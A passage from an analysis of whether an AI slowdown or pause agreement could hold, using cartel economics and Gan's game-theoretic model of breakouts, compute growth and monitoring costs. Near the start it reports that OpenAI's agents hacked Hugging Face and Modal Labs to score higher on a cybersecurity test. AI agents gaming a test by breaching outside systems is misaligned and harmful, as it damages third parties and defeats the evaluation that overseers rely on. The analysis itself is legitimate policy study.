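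Companies that can't borrow buy fewer chips, but those with large compute bills also care less about profits several years away. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to collapse when a member couldn't cover its interest payments. A developer in that position could raise cash by using more of its compute to serve customers, as Larsen and Dean's plan would require anyway. It could also gamble on a secret advance to win investors back. OpenAI avoided one source of pressure by deciding not to go public in 2026. Berkowitz reported that Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

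An algorithmic advance weakens an existing agreement because a cheater needs fewer chips, which are what inspectors can count. If there is no agreement yet, an advance may make people want one. Faster progress was one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing a slowdown.

His other reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents, which the company revealed on 21 July. The agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. Accidents like this make developers more willing to hold back, at least while people remember them. The theft of a leading model would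 make them less willing, because the thief could continue developing it while they paused.

A war between the United States and China would probably end any AI slowdown agreement between them, since each would want a military advantage quickly and neither would welcome the other's inspectors. The 2026 conflict with Iran involved only one of the two leading AI powers, so it is weak evidence of how an agreement would fare in such a war.

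### Compute that keeps piling up

An oil exporter that cuts output for two years can't sell the withheld oil all at once, because its wells limit how fast it can pump. But AI developers that pause training can keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch those chips to research. A breakout, meaning a return to full-speed development by a party that had agreed to hold back, therefore gets faster with each month of the pause.

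Larsen and Dean's plan would give companies the means to break out from the start. A company that moved the 51 per cent of its compute that serves customers to capabilities R&D would have 3.7 times as much for that work. Customers would notice immediately, so a careful cheat would divert newly installed chips instead.

Forethought compares the accumulating compute to dry tinder. Its example is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause software progress from about 2030 while continuing to build data centres. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

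Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of stopping construction of chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add compute later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. Another is that gaining capability from extra compute is probably safer than gaining it from better software, because with enough compute developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read.

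Pausing earlier would also help, because a cheat would then need longer to reach dangerous capabilities. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit based on how long that would take. A harmless model could still be too close to a dangerous one. The post cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent.

### A shrinking response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how growing compute would affect a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. In a simplified version where its own research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up in

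ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *δ* = 0.132 and *u* = 3.9, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months.

The full model also starts at 12 months, but compute then doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. While both countries keep to the pause, the gap between their AI models stays the same, but the later the follower breaks out, the less time it needs to catch up.

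The catch-up time determines the leader's response window, the time it has to act on a breakout before the follower's gain becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does, it restarts its own development and both get 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if its chance of going undetected is at most

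(2.5 − 1) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 0.68.

Inspectors thus need at least a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout within the window. When the window is shorter, they have to look harder to reach 32 per cent, so monitoring costs more.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
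| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would cost more than the agreement is worth.

Stopping a breakout also takes much more monitoring than deterring one. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, that would place a burden of about 5.2 on each country, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

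### What moves the date

The table shows how Gan's result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Catch-up time needed, months | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
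| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last for nearly all of the planned 36-month pause. A breakout after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause was due to end.

Matched safety research, by contrast, makes a joint pause safer. Gan models this by lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth more, so countries will pay more for monitoring and have less to gain from cheating. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

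These dates are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and says no evidence guides the model's values for survival and strategic control. Of the inputs Gan varied one at a time, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute changed the date most. The model also gives the leader a fixed 12 months to profit from its own breakout. If compute growth shortened that period too, cooperation might last only until month 12.4.

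Whether a breakout is decisive also depends on how the term is defined. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as losing the strategic position. But in the same scenario, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only finishing first counted.

In the last row of the table, a follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months. That is discouraging for a voluntary agreement among American companies, which are much closer to one another than Gan's two countries. However, companies, unlike countries, could rely on a government to enforce the limit.

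A pause that breaks down could leave everyone worse off than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause may use up political will and the leader's advantage while compute accumulates. It adds that even a simple slowdown is still probably better than none.

### When the cheat keeps its lead

Members of the four-firm cartel punish a cheat by returning to ordinary competition, which cuts its profit to 256. A developer that breaks out may still have the best model after its rivals resume full-speed development. Suppose it then earns 450 a quarter instead of 256. Restraint pays only if

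400 ≥ 625 × (1 − d^T) + 450 × d^T.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 625 and 450, so it is always at least 450, and no discount factor makes restraint worthwhile, however quickly the others discover the breach. Even a smaller lasting advantage makes an agreement fragile. If the cheat later earns 350, the longest detection lag at which restraint is still worthwhile at *d* = 0.95 falls from nine quarters to three.

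Other members would therefore need a way to take away the advantage gained by cheating. A government could ban a company from selling or using a model it had trained in breach of the limit, much as the Connally Act barred hot oil from interstate trade. That could bring the cheat's later profit below 400, but its researchers would still know what they had learned, and a foreign government could ignore the ban.

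Plan A includes a much harsher punishment for countries. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat, because a country that destroyed a cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. The cheat could still keep its lead by copying its model elsewhere first. Saudi Arabia's price wars of 1986 and 2020 were expensive, but it could end them by cutting output again.

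A threat to resume racing may not be credible either. In Gan's main example, a race between the two countries has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would still resume racing if it caught the follower cheating. In the scenario used for the rest of the model, a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible. With these risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

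### Short leads and shared fear

The inequality with 450 assumes that the cheat's advantage lasts forever. So far, leads in AI have usually lasted only months.

Suppose instead that the cheat earns 625 until the others discover the breach, 450 for two more quarters, and 256 once they have caught up. At *d* = 0.95, the agreement survives a detection lag of up to eight quarters, only one fewer than in the original example. If the others discover the breach after one quarter, restraint would still earn more than cheating even if the cheat's lead lasted 22 quarters.

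This is a good reply as long as leads stay short. But most of the evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI could rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few weeks might grow instead of shrinking. Forethought fears that under Plan A a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week.

Fear of an accident could also deter cheating, because a catastrophe would hurt the cheat too. Suppose the cheat keeps earning 450, but its breakout creates a risk each quarter of a catastrophe that would end its profits for good. At *d* = 0.95 and with a lag of one quarter, cheating becomes unprofitable once that risk exceeds about 0.8 per cent. The AI Futures Project's example of a risk ceiling, 1 per cent a month, is about 3 per cent a quarter, almost four times as high. A company that believed its breakout carried that much risk would have reason to hold back even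 if nobody could punish it.

OpenAI's pause after the July incident is the best evidence for this view. The company stopped training without an agreement, and no rival would have punished it for continuing. Amodei also argues that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares this slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with a deterrent, according to ABC News.

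But fear restrains only those who think their own actions are dangerous. A company that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals' may decide breaking the agreement first is the safest choice, especially if it suspects they are about to do the same. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A long agreement would also have to survive changes of government, and a new president might be less afraid of AI than the one who signed it.
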